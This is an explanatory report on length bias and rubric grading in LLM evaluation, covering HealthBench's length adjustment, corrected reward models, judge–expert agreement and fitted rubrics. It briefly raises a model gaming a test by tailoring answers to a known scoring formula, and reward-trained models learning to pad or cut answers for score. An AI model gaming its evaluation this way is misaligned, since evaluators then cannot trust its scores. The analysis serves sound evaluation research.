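Answers of 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words of English, keep their original score. Beyond that, a model loses 2.99 points on a 100-point scale for every 500 additional characters, and shorter answers earn a bonus at the same rate. If *L* is the average length in characters,

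adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (L − 2,000) / 500.

GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, 2,222 over the 2,000-character limit. Dividing the excess by 500 gives 4.44, and multiplying that by 2.99 gives a deduction of 13.3 points, so its score fell from 64.2 to 50.9. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,764 characters, so it gained 1.4 points.

| Model | Raw score | Average length | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
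|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | −13.3 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | −5.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | −3.9 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | −1.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | −1.9 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | −1.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | +1.4 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | +0.4 | 55.8 |

After the adjustment, GPT-5.1 drops from first place to last, and Sol moves from seventh to joint second. GPT-5, the oldest model in the table, has the highest adjusted score, but six of the eight models are within two points of each other. OpenAI says HealthBench is approaching a limit beyond which differences between leading models are mostly noise. It recommends HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians, to measure further progress.

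According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company calculated the rate of 2.99 points per 500 characters by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how their scores changed with length. If a higher setting adds a useful warning and a useless paragraph about history, the points for the warning count towards the rate. The adjustment therefore removes the average benefit of writing more, including the part that a patient would want. A longer answer can still raise a model's adjusted score, but only if the extra text adds more than 2.99 points per 500 characters.

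The length adjustment isn't severe for a single answer. The two nosebleed answers from the opening example have about 187 and 788 characters, counting spaces. Under HealthBench's scoring formula they earned 55.6 and 77.8 points out of 100, and the adjustment would raise them to 66.4 and 85.0. The 600 extra characters reduce the long answer's lead by 3.6 points, but each of the nine relevant points is worth about 11. At this rate, an answer could use 1,800 more characters to meet one more criterion and still score slightly higher.

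### What the other rates suggest

OpenAI uses a different rate for each version of HealthBench. Its models gained the most from extra length on HealthBench Hard and almost nothing on HealthBench Consensus.

One explanation is that some versions leave more room for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol had a raw score of 95.3 on Consensus, so it could gain at most 4.7 points there, compared with 68.9 on Hard, where it scored 31.1. The last column below divides each rate by the points Sol was missing.

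| Version | Points per 500 characters | Sol's raw score | Rate as a share of missing points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.20 | 95.3 | 4.3% |
| Professional | 1.47 | 64.1 | 4.1% |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 55.6 | 6.7% |
| Hard | 3.92 | 31.1 | 5.7% |

The rates differ by a factor of almost 20, but as a share of the missing points they are all between 4% and 7%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used several models to set the rates, while the last column uses only Sol. Still, it suggests that the low rate for Consensus mostly reflects its high scores, so the rate isn't good evidence that Consensus grades answers without rewarding length.

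Professional has a lower rate than its scores alone would suggest. Answers to its questions are also longer (Sol averaged 3,228 characters), so they may already contain the most valuable points before a model adds more text. The correction matters less on Professional, where the eight models rank in the same order before and after it, although GPT-5.1 loses 8.4 points.

On the main HealthBench benchmark, the length adjustment can account for much of a model's apparent progress. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August, the raw score rose by 1.2 points, from 50.9 to 52.1, but the adjusted score rose by 3.6, from 51.4 to 55.0. Two-thirds of the adjusted gain came from shorter answers. On HealthBench Professional, the gain was almost the same with the adjustment (15.6 points) as without it (15.9).

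### Is one rate enough?

OpenAI's method adjusts for length with a straight line, but the benefit of length should shrink as an answer grows, because the first extra paragraph probably contains more important advice than the tenth. Dubois and colleagues built this assumption into AlpacaEval with the tanh function. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the length bias of scoring models is non-linear.

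Whether the line stays straight could matter a great deal for GPT-5.1, whose answers were by far the longest. As an illustration, if extra text stopped earning points at 3,000 characters and every GPT-5.1 answer were the model's average length, its deduction would be 6.0 points instead of 13.3 and its adjusted score would be 58.2. The other seven models average less than 3,000 characters, so their scores would stay the same, and GPT-5.1 would rank first instead of last. Its last place therefore depends on longer answers continuing to earn points at a steady rate well past 3,000 characters.

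The linear length correction can also reward very short answers that help no one. If the line continued down to zero length, an empty reply would get a bonus of 12 points on HealthBench and almost 16 on HealthBench Hard.

A single rate also applies the same penalty for 500 characters to every question, although a request for a complicated treatment plan needs more text than a question about a nosebleed. This matters less for rankings, because every model answers the same questions. Suppose one model writes 500 characters on an easy question and 3,500 on a hard one, while another writes 2,000 on both. Both average 2,000, so a linear penalty affects them equally. If the first model has divided its words more sensibly, its raw score should be higher, and a linear penalty preserves that advantage. A curved penalty could favour one model over the other just because of how it distributed its text.

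The objection is much stronger if a developer trains a model on the adjusted score. Training rewards individual answers, so a model would learn to cut any passage that earned less than 2.99 points per 500 characters, which could include a long but necessary explanation of how to taper a medicine. OpenAI says it doesn't include the details of the penalty in its models' prompts, which prevents a model from deliberately tailoring its answers to the formula during the test.

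The rate does not account for the user either. A rubric can include a criterion about how much detail the user needs, but the length adjustment is the same for a doctor as for a patient. The rate also comes from OpenAI's own models. For another company's model, the correction would be too large if the extra paragraphs contained more useful material, and too small if they contained less.

### Letting the question decide how much length counts

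Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tried to make a scoring model take the question into account. Their model produces a quality score *q* and a length score *l* for each answer, then reads the prompt and calculates a weight *w* for length. The final score is

q + w × l.

*w* could be high for a request to explain something in simple terms, because people often want a fuller answer, and close to zero for a question about what gives garlic its spice. During training, the researchers minimize *q*'s correlation with length and maximize *l*'s, so that the two scores measure different things.

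The system was trained on human preferences from WebGPT, a collection of 19,600 comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. The table compares the system with an ordinary scoring model and two earlier corrections. One correction balances the training data so that longer answers don't win more often. The other, ODIN, learns a separate length score and then discards it.

| Scoring model | Agreement with people | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer |
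|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The ordinary model was wrong about most of the cases in which people chose the shorter answer. The two earlier corrections fixed many of these errors but introduced so many new ones that overall agreement with people's choices fell. The adaptive model fixed more errors than it introduced.

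Training with the adaptive scores also produced a somewhat better chatbot. Bu and colleagues trained one chatbot with these scores and another with the ordinary ones, then had GPT-4o compare their answers. The adaptive version won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, and its answers were about 13% shorter on average. This result is a little more credible because GPT-4o was one of the judges that showed no clear length bias in Soumik's padding test.

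With two other base models, however, the adaptive version agreed with people slightly less often than the ordinary one (63.3% against 64.5%, and 62.9% against 63.3%), though it still did clearly better than the earlier corrections. The method therefore seems to avoid most of the damage from correcting for length, but there is only weak evidence that it makes a scoring model more accurate.

The researchers also call a question "length-sensitive" whenever people chose the longer of its two answers. But people may have chosen that answer because it was correct, so the label doesn't show that the question needed a long answer. Since *w* depends only on the prompt, two users who type the same words get the same weight. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* deals with one part of this problem, the case where the user states a length. Its scoring model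 separates people's preferences about content from the length the prompt asks for.

### Teaching a scoring model to ignore padding

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, ask how a score would change if an answer said the same thing in fewer words, and train the scoring model on examples of such answers. Their method doesn't require a rate or a weight.

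Suppose a scoring model rates a long answer A above a short answer B. The researchers have GPT-4o-mini rewrite A at B's length with the same meaning. If the scoring model now rates B above the rewrite, this suggests that A originally scored higher because of its length, since its content hasn't changed. The researchers make several such rewrites and flag the pair if B scores higher in more than half of the comparisons.

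Kim and colleagues selected 49,861 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and 47.4% of them were flagged. This suggests that in nearly half of these pairs there was no good reason other than length for the scoring model's choice. Because of how the pairs were selected, the figure doesn't estimate how often length decides preferences in general.

The researchers then trained scoring models on the flipped pairs, with B as the correct choice. They added pairs of equally long answers, one with worse content, to teach the model to detect quality as well as ignore padding. The training set had about 412,000 examples in total. They then used the corrected scoring model to train a small chatbot with 3 billion parameters and compared it with one trained on the original scores.

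| Measure | Original scoring model | Corrected scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval | 28.5% | 32.6% |
| Chatbot's length-controlled win rate | 19.0% | 37.2% |
| Scoring model's accuracy when people chose a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| Scoring model's accuracy on ordinary chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |

The chatbot's answers became 45% shorter, and its win rate rose even without correction for length. An evaluator therefore can't attribute the gain to the length-controlled score, which favours short answers by design. ODIN also produced short answers in this experiment, but its uncorrected win rate was only 11.3%.

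The scoring model itself is less impressive. When people had chosen a much shorter answer, the original model matched their choice only a quarter of the time, which shows a clear bias towards length. The corrected model matched it about half the time, which is the level of chance. The correction removed the preference for longer answers, but the model still couldn't recognise why the shorter one was better. On the ordinary chat questions in RewardBench, its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, again about chance. Kim and colleagues say that their method doesn't compromise general performance, but the slight rise in the average across all four categories, from 48.6% to 50.6%, hides the large loss on ordinary chat.

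The method also relies on GPT-4o-mini to shorten an answer without losing anything important. Another model checked that the meaning had survived, but such a check could miss a small omission. If a rewrite of the long nosebleed answer left out the warning about a blow to the head, a scoring model should change its preference, but the training data would train it to treat the warning as padding.

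## Whether rubrics and people choose the same answer

Developers often defend a rubric by saying that it agrees with human judgement. This can mean that a model judge applies each criterion as a person would, that two people apply each criterion the same way, or that people prefer the answer with the higher total score. Even when judges agree closely on each criterion, people may prefer the answer with the lower total.

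Suppose a model judge and a physician check both nosebleed answers against the nine relevant points and give the same verdict all 18 times. The long answer scores eight points and the short one scores five. If 70 out of 100 people with a minor nosebleed would rather have the short answer, the higher-scoring answer is the wrong choice for those 70. A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because this one made no mistakes.

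A judge can misapply criteria without changing which answer wins. Suppose a judge overlooks two points in the long answer and one in the short answer. Three of the 18 verdicts are then wrong, but the long answer still wins, six to four.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that verdicts on a rubric's criteria determine which answer scores higher, but knowing which answer was preferred doesn't show which criteria each one met. If people vote for the short answer, an evaluator can't tell from the votes whether they disliked the passage on humidifiers or didn't need the warning about head injuries.

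### Agreement on single criteria

For yes-or-no verdicts, every disagreement counts equally, so Cohen's kappa has a simpler formula than it did for HelpSteer2's ratings:

κ = (p_observed − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance).

Suppose two graders check 100 criteria and each marks 80 as met. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. Fleiss' kappa also corrects for chance agreement, but works with three or more graders.

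Macro F1 measures how well a judge reproduces another grader's verdicts, which are treated as correct. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of the met criteria that the judge marked as met. F1 weights them equally, like TREC's F measure with β = 1. The evaluator calculates F1 for "not met" in the same way and averages the two F1 scores. In the example, the graders agree that 74 criteria are met and 14 are not, which gives F1 scores of 0.925 and 0.70 and a macro F1 of 0.81. A judge that marked everything as met would be right 80% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

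Several benchmarks report these statistics for criteria that experts wrote. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had two experts and several model judges grade answers to 101 tasks in law and finance. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) did the same for reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) and *DRBench Pro* (2026) cover reports by AI research agents.

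| Benchmark | Who agreed with whom | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | Best model judge and experts | Cohen's kappa | 0.61 |
| PRBench | Two experts | Cohen's kappa | 0.59 |
| PRBench | Best model judge and experts | Macro F1 | 0.80 |
| PRBench | Two experts | Macro F1 | 0.81 |
| ProfBench | Best model judge and experts | Macro F1 | 0.79 |
| ProfBench | Experts | Fleiss' kappa | 0.91 |
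| ResearchRubrics | Three model judges and experts | Macro F1 | 0.72–0.76 |
| DRBench Pro | Two annotators | Cohen's kappa | 0.84 |

In PRBench, the best judges agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did. In ProfBench, the experts rarely disagreed, so the judge's errors are probably mistakes rather than disputes over unclear criteria. The same macro F1 of about 0.8 can therefore mean that a judge agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other, or much less well.

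Experts can also accept a criterion and then disagree about whether an answer meets it. In PRBench, independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, but their agreement on whether answers met them was only 0.59, measured by kappa.

Most of these verdicts are about content. In ProfBench, only 3% of the criteria concern style, which includes formatting and clarity. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, its macro F1 was 0.80 for criteria about extracting information and 0.66 for those about style. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoned before answering and scored 0.81 and 0.77. So a high overall score is weak evidence that a judge can recognise an answer with too much detail.

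Yes-or-no verdicts also make agreement easier by ignoring degrees. When *ResearchRubrics* allowed a third verdict, "partially satisfied", macro F1 fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of that drop is inevitable, since a random guess is less likely to be right with three options than with two. But the amount of detail often determines whether an answer meets a criterion fully or only partly. An answer that says "pinch your nose for a while" partly meets a criterion about pinching it for 10 to 15 minutes, but a judge using a yes-or-no rubric must mark the criterion as met or unmet. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement between judges and experts by 3% to 4% with two verdicts and by 2% to 3% with three.

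For HealthBench, *ResearchRubrics* cites a macro F1 of 0.709 between the model judge and physicians. However, the physicians' verdicts are an unreliable standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. If those two disagree, there is no majority verdict to check the model judge against.

Graders can also agree perfectly on a badly written criterion. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) audited the criteria of HealthBench Professional with a model judge, which flagged 29.6% as containing more than one requirement. If a criterion is "tells the user to lean forward and pinch the nose", an answer that mentions only pinching gets no points, but it would get half if the criterion were split in two. If the criterion used "or" instead of "and", the same answer would get full points, and splitting the criterion would lower its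 score. In the audit, splitting such criteria changed scores in the affected conversations by up to 15.9 percentage points, in opposite directions for "and" and "or" criteria. The ranking of the six models tested stayed the same.

The choice of judge can affect whether two systems' scores differ significantly. *Autorubric* (2026) used two judges to grade three research systems on 931 criteria, and the judges agreed only moderately. The scores of Google's and OpenAI's systems differed significantly when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge (p = 0.003), but not when Gemini 3 Flash was (p = 0.219).

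### Does the preferred answer get the higher total?

Some 2026 evidence suggests that rubrics bring a scoring model's choices closer to people's. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested a scoring model for the Yuanbao search service on 2,000 pairs of result sets that people had compared. The model picked the same set as people 79.3% of the time with a rubric and 68.7% without one. Agreement fell to 72.8% when the researchers removed the negative criteria, but only to 79.0% when they gave every criterion equal weight. For this task, including negative criteria mattered far more than adjusting the weights. However, people were judging search results for usefulness, authority and freshness, so the effect may differ in size for chatbot answers.

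In *BankerToolBench* (2026), bankers compared pairs of AI-made documents without knowing which model had made them. Rubric scores aligned with the bankers' preferences, but in one comparison of models the scores matched their views on accuracy much better than their views on formatting. The researchers intended this, since the senior bankers they consulted wanted the rubrics to give most of the weight to technical correctness. Rubric scores can therefore differ from people's overall choices because the rubric's writers decided that part of what people like shouldn't count for much.

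*ProactBench* (2026) gave a model the rubric before it wrote its answer. In 144 comparisons, eight paid workers preferred that answer to an ordinary one about 80% of the time. This suggests that the criteria described things people wanted, but it doesn't show that people would prefer whichever of two ordinary answers had the higher total score on the rubric.

*JudgmentBench* reports the clearest result against rubrics. Yang and colleagues had attorneys from the same pool grade the same 30 legal tasks in two ways, collecting 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences. The preferences matched the intended order of quality 66.9% of the time, while the rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Comparing documents also took less than half as long as scoring them.

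But the better documents were nearly always longer, and length accounted for an estimated 13.3 percentage points of the attorneys' preference in the experiment with reversed lengths. Subtracting that from 66.9% leaves 53.6%, about the same as the rubric. This comparison is rough, because the 13.3 points come from a smaller set of comparisons and length may also have affected the rubric scores. Still, the attorneys' choices may have matched the intended order better than the rubric did partly because the attorneys favored longer documents.

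In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared experts' rankings of scientific reports with a score that averages four measures: the share of necessary points covered, the share of paragraphs that address the question, and two checks on citations. Five experts ranked the reports three at a time, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each set. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.25 for individual reports and at least 0.40 when the researchers first averaged the scores for each system.

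Averaging over many questions helps because random errors tend to cancel out. If people always prefer model A's answers to model B's, and a rubric has a 60% chance of picking A's answer on each question, then over 100 questions it will favour A more often than B about 97% of the time. A rubric may therefore be good enough to rank systems but too unreliable to train a model, since training rewards individual answers. Averaging doesn't remove errors that always go the same way, so if the rubric fails whenever people prefer the shorter answer, a concise model will lose however many questions the evaluator adds.

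The experts in that study agreed with each other on only 55.0% of their comparisons, and the score agreed with them on 51.6%. Hwang and colleagues list agreement rates for other benchmarks. In ResearchQA, experts agreed with each other 84% of the time and with the automated score 75% of the time. In OpenScholar, the figures were 68% and 50%.

Evaluators can make such figures look better by leaving out close calls. *Rubricon* tested rubrics against human preferences using only comparisons in which the two rubric scores differed by more than 0.10. This left between 46% and 62% of 3,441 comparisons, depending on how the rubrics were generated. Accuracy on those comparisons shows how often a rubric is right when it clearly favours one answer, but a developer also has to decide what to do with the excluded ones.

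Rubric scores and people's preferences may also differ because length affects them differently. In *ProfBench*, changing GPT-5's verbosity setting from medium to high lengthened its reports by about a third, from 5,388 to 7,133 characters, but raised the score by only 1.1 points. A rater who likes thorough-looking reports might switch to the longer one even though the two score nearly the same, and that disagreement wouldn't necessarily mean the rubric is wrong.

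### Nine features of a preferred answer

Jahan and colleagues used LFQA-HP-1M, their dataset of 1.3 million preferences, to study which qualities explain people's choices. The preferences cover about 300,000 questions. Llama 4 selected these questions from roughly 900,000 prompts, choosing those that need a factual explanation of several sentences. The selection criteria exclude requests for personal advice, so the nosebleed question would probably not qualify.

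For the analysis, the researchers sampled 5,074 pairs, about 70% of them from Reddit and Stack Exchange. They scored every answer on nine features and fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the two answers. In simplified form,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−D), where D = Σ w_k (A_k − B_k).

A_k and B_k are the two answers' scores on feature *k*, and w_k is the weight of that feature.

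| Feature | How the researchers scored it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Language model, 1 to 5 | 0.591 |
| Completeness | Language model, 1 to 5 | 0.407 |
| Conciseness | Lexical density | 0.175 |
| Use of examples | Language model, yes or no | 0.121 |
| Fluency | Language model, 1 to 3 | 0.092 |
| Factuality | Language model, checking claims | 0.052 |
| Specificity | Trained classifier | 0.042 |
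| Grammar | Grammar checker | −0.038 |
| Relevance | Language model, 1 to 5 | −0.308 |

If the weights apply to scores on these scales, an answer that scores one point higher in completeness, with all other scores equal, has a 60% chance of winning. The chance is 64% for a one-point lead in coherence and 54% for a one-point lead in conciseness. An answer that is one point more complete but one point less concise would win about 56% of the time.

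The weight for conciseness is really a weight for lexical density, so it doesn't show that people like shorter answers. Lexical density rises when a writer drops small words such as "the" and "that". The note "Nosebleed: sit, lean forward, pinch nose" would score very high. So would a page of such notes about Kiesselbach's plexus and silver nitrate, because the measure doesn't depend on length. A proper test would need people to mark unnecessary sentences, or a baseline to compare answers with, such as the shortest sufficient answer.

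Taken literally, the negative weight for relevance means that people preferred the less relevant of two otherwise equal answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers may have scored high on relevance but been less popular with people. But they instructed the scoring model to penalise redundancy and excess information under relevance, so wordy answers should have scored lower. A simpler explanation is that relevance overlaps with completeness and coherence. The scoring instructions for both relevance and completeness include how well an answer covers the question's main points. When features overlap this much, a regression can give one a large positive weight and another a negative weight, even though neither weight means much on its own. The overlap also makes the exact weight for completeness uncertain.

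The regression predicted people's choices with 68.3% accuracy on pairs it hadn't seen. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored 68.3%, Llama 4 Scout 68.4% and GPT-4o 69.4%. Giving GPT-4o the definitions of all nine features raised its accuracy only to 69.8%. The researchers present the regression as a transparent alternative to a model judge. Its weights are visible, but language models scored six of the nine features, including the two with the largest weights, so much of the judging is still hidden.

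Another advantage of a numerical total is that it can't produce a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. GPT-4o's choices were circular in 4.7% of the cases where the researchers could test for this, compared with 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini.

To test for verbosity bias, Jahan and colleagues looked at the cases where a model judge disagreed with people.

| Judge | People chose the shorter answer, judge the longer | People chose the longer answer, judge the shorter |
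|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 248 | 171 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 248 | 184 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 232 | 199 |

They conclude that GPT-4o and Gemini favour long answers and that Llama is nearly balanced. This doesn't follow from the counts alone, because they depend on how often people chose the shorter answer. If people chose it in 59% of all pairs, a judge whose mistakes had nothing to do with length would produce GPT-4o's numbers. If people usually chose the longer answer, as in most of the studies of raters, the judge's bias would be stronger than it appears from the counts. An evaluator would need separate error rates for pairs where people chose the shorter answer and pairs where they chose the longer one, which Bu and colleagues reported for their scoring models.

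Many of the labels are also poor evidence of how much detail an individual reader wanted. A forum comment's score reflects everyone who voted, including people who didn't ask the question and may have found the comment more amusing than informative.

### What caregivers wanted from medical answers

People who have the problem themselves may judge detail differently. Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, surveyed 191 American caregivers of children. GPT-4o answered 40 clinician-approved questions about common childhood infections in a brief, formal, evidence-based or empathetic style. Each caregiver read two answers to each of three questions, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and then rated their overall satisfaction.

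The researchers took the eight qualities from existing evaluation frameworks, which rely mostly on experts and earlier literature. Before seeing any answers, more than 80% of participants gave accuracy and credibility one of the top two ratings for importance. The table uses their later ratings to show the odds ratio of higher overall satisfaction for each extra point on a quality, after adjusting for the other seven.

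| Quality | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 | 1.95–3.27 |
| Thoroughness (depth of detail) | 2.15 | 1.69–2.73 |
| Accuracy, as the caregiver perceived it | 1.81 | 1.38–2.36 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 | 1.43–2.13 |
| Credibility | 1.52 | 1.19–1.94 |
| Empathy and warmth | 1.48 | 1.27–1.72 |
| Clarity | 1.45 | 1.14–1.86 |
| Comprehensiveness (range of aspects covered) | 1.05 | 0.82–1.33 |

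Of the eight qualities, only comprehensiveness had no significant association with caregivers' satisfaction, although it is the closest to what a checklist of separate points measures. Caregivers were more satisfied with deeper answers, but not detectably more satisfied with broader ones. This difference is tentative, because people may not separate depth from breadth as neatly as the definitions do, and thoroughness may account for some of the effect of comprehensiveness. The interval for comprehensiveness also includes a modest benefit.

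Usefulness may rank first partly because it means nearly the same thing as satisfaction. The same person also gave all nine ratings at once, so a good overall impression could have raised them all. The ratings show only whether an answer seemed accurate, and a caregiver could be very satisfied with a confident answer that gave the wrong dose.

The written comments explain more than the ratings. Among 415 negative comments, 120 complained that an answer was too long or didn't get to the point, and 116 that it lacked detail. Huang and colleagues found that people who asked for more detail were often missing something specific. They wanted to know how serious the symptoms were, how long to wait, which signs to watch for and when to see a doctor. Others wanted a reason for the advice, including one who said that a short answer "seemed like the Temu answer to an Amazon question". Some wanted a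 source they recognised.

An answer can be too long and still leave out when to go to hospital, and a single rating for the amount of detail would miss this. The researchers propose rating how efficiently an answer gives people what they need to make a decision. A rubric could approximate that rating by requiring the next step, the warning signs and the time limit, and penalising material that doesn't support any of them.

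The qualities also didn't include how well an answer leads into a conversation, though several caregivers wanted a concise first reply and the chance to ask for more. Caregivers' views on disclaimers depended on the risk. Many welcomed advice to consult a doctor in an answer about dosage, but some found it patronising after basic facts. A criterion that only checks whether a disclaimer is present would give full credit in both cases.

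Participants read fixed texts and weren't looking after a sick child then, so the survey can't show what they would do with the advice. It also didn't vary length separately from style, so the complaints about length show what people noticed, but not how many words would have satisfied them.

### Fitting rubrics to people's choices

A developer can search for criteria that reproduce choices people have already made, instead of asking experts what matters. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) train two models to do this. One writes a rubric for each question, and the other judges answers against it. Both start from Qwen3-8B, and training alternates between them, using pairs of answers in which the preferred one is known.

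While the judge stays fixed, the rubric writer proposes several rubrics for a question. The judge scores both answers with each one, and

reward = 1 if the preferred answer scores higher, otherwise 0, minus a penalty for a long or repetitive rubric.

The penalty applies to the length of the rubric, not the answer. The developers then hold the rubric writer fixed and train the judge. The judge scores each answer several times and earns a reward for each score that falls on the correct side of the other answer's average score.

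Comparing with an average reduces the effect of the judge's inconsistency. If the true gap between two answers is Δ, the random variation in each score is σ, and the judge scores each answer *n* times, the chance of recovering the preference is

Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. When Δ equals σ, the chance is 76% with one scoring and 81% with four.

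The method also addresses ties, which are common when every verdict is yes or no. Two answers that each meet six of nine criteria get the same total, even if everyone prefers one of them. The judge therefore scores each criterion as the probability it assigns to "true" minus the probability it assigns to "false". If it assigns a 90% probability to one answer meeting a criterion and 60% to the other, the answers get 0.8 and 0.2 instead of a point each. On InfoBench, a test of following instructions, this turned 98 of 140 ties into correct choices, compared with 63 for random scores. On a second test, IFBench, it resolved 68 of 115 ties correctly, only one more than random scores, though random scores also made many previously correct choices wrong.

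On HelpSteer3, the finished system chose the same answer as people 70.2% of the time, up from 67.5% before reinforcement learning. Combining five attempts raised this to 72.0%. However, a larger commercial model scored 70.3% when asked for an overall judgement without a rubric.

Other fitted rubrics have similar limits. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and the fitted rubrics reached 65.7% on new pairs. The researchers call 71.4% a practical upper bound, but a rubric could in principle exceed it. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so a rubric that always chose the majority's favourite would match an average expert about 86% of the time (0.578 + 0.422 × 2/3). Disagreement among the experts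 therefore may not explain the rubrics' remaining errors.

The main objection to fitting is that a rubric can end up favoring whatever people reward, including length. The reward in RUBRIC-ARROW depends only on whether the preferred answer wins. If people chose the longer answer in 65 of 100 pairs, a rubric that favored more examples, options and background could earn the reward in most of them, and its criteria would look like sensible demands for content. *SurveyLens* (2026) suggests a similar problem with formatting, since experts who compared the content of long academic surveys may have been partly reacting to titles and headings.

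Jiang and colleagues used the fitted rubrics to train another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on AlpacaEval.

| Model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| One round of training on chosen and rejected answers | 49.1% | 45.7% |
| Repeated rounds | 51.4% | 45.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on the rubric score | 50.9% | 49.3% |

In every case the ordinary win rate rose more than the length-controlled one, which suggests that the trained models also wrote longer answers. Repeating the training added 2.3 points to the ordinary win rate and nothing to the length-controlled one. But the length-controlled win rate rose by 9 to 13 points overall, so a preference for longer answers can't account for most of the improvement.

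Defenders of fitted rubrics can also reply that the criteria are in plain words, so a developer can find and delete one that rewards more background. A preference for length inside an ordinary scoring model is much harder to find. The rubrics can even correct for superficial appeal. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a competing system's rubric rewarded conciseness, clear organisation and a neutral tone, and an inaccurate answer about birdwatching won. The better answer won under RUBRIC-ARROW's criteria, which focused on answering the question accurately.

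Another remedy is to choose more carefully whose preferences to fit. For *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians judged each of 7,034 medical comparisons that other raters had already labeled. The physicians agreed with each other more than with the original labels, although they were unanimous on only 55.2% of the pairs. Experts should be less likely to favor confidently wrong answers, but the attorneys' choices suggest that experts still favor longer answers.

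Criteria that perfectly predict experts' choices could still leave out something important. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) argues that pairwise preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety, and the nosebleed question shows how preference and safety can differ. Suppose one user in 50 takes blood-thinning medicine. A criterion about that medicine would rarely decide which answer people prefer, so a method that selects criteria to predict their choices could drop it with little loss of accuracy. A physician would keep it because an answer that ignores the medicine could harm that user.
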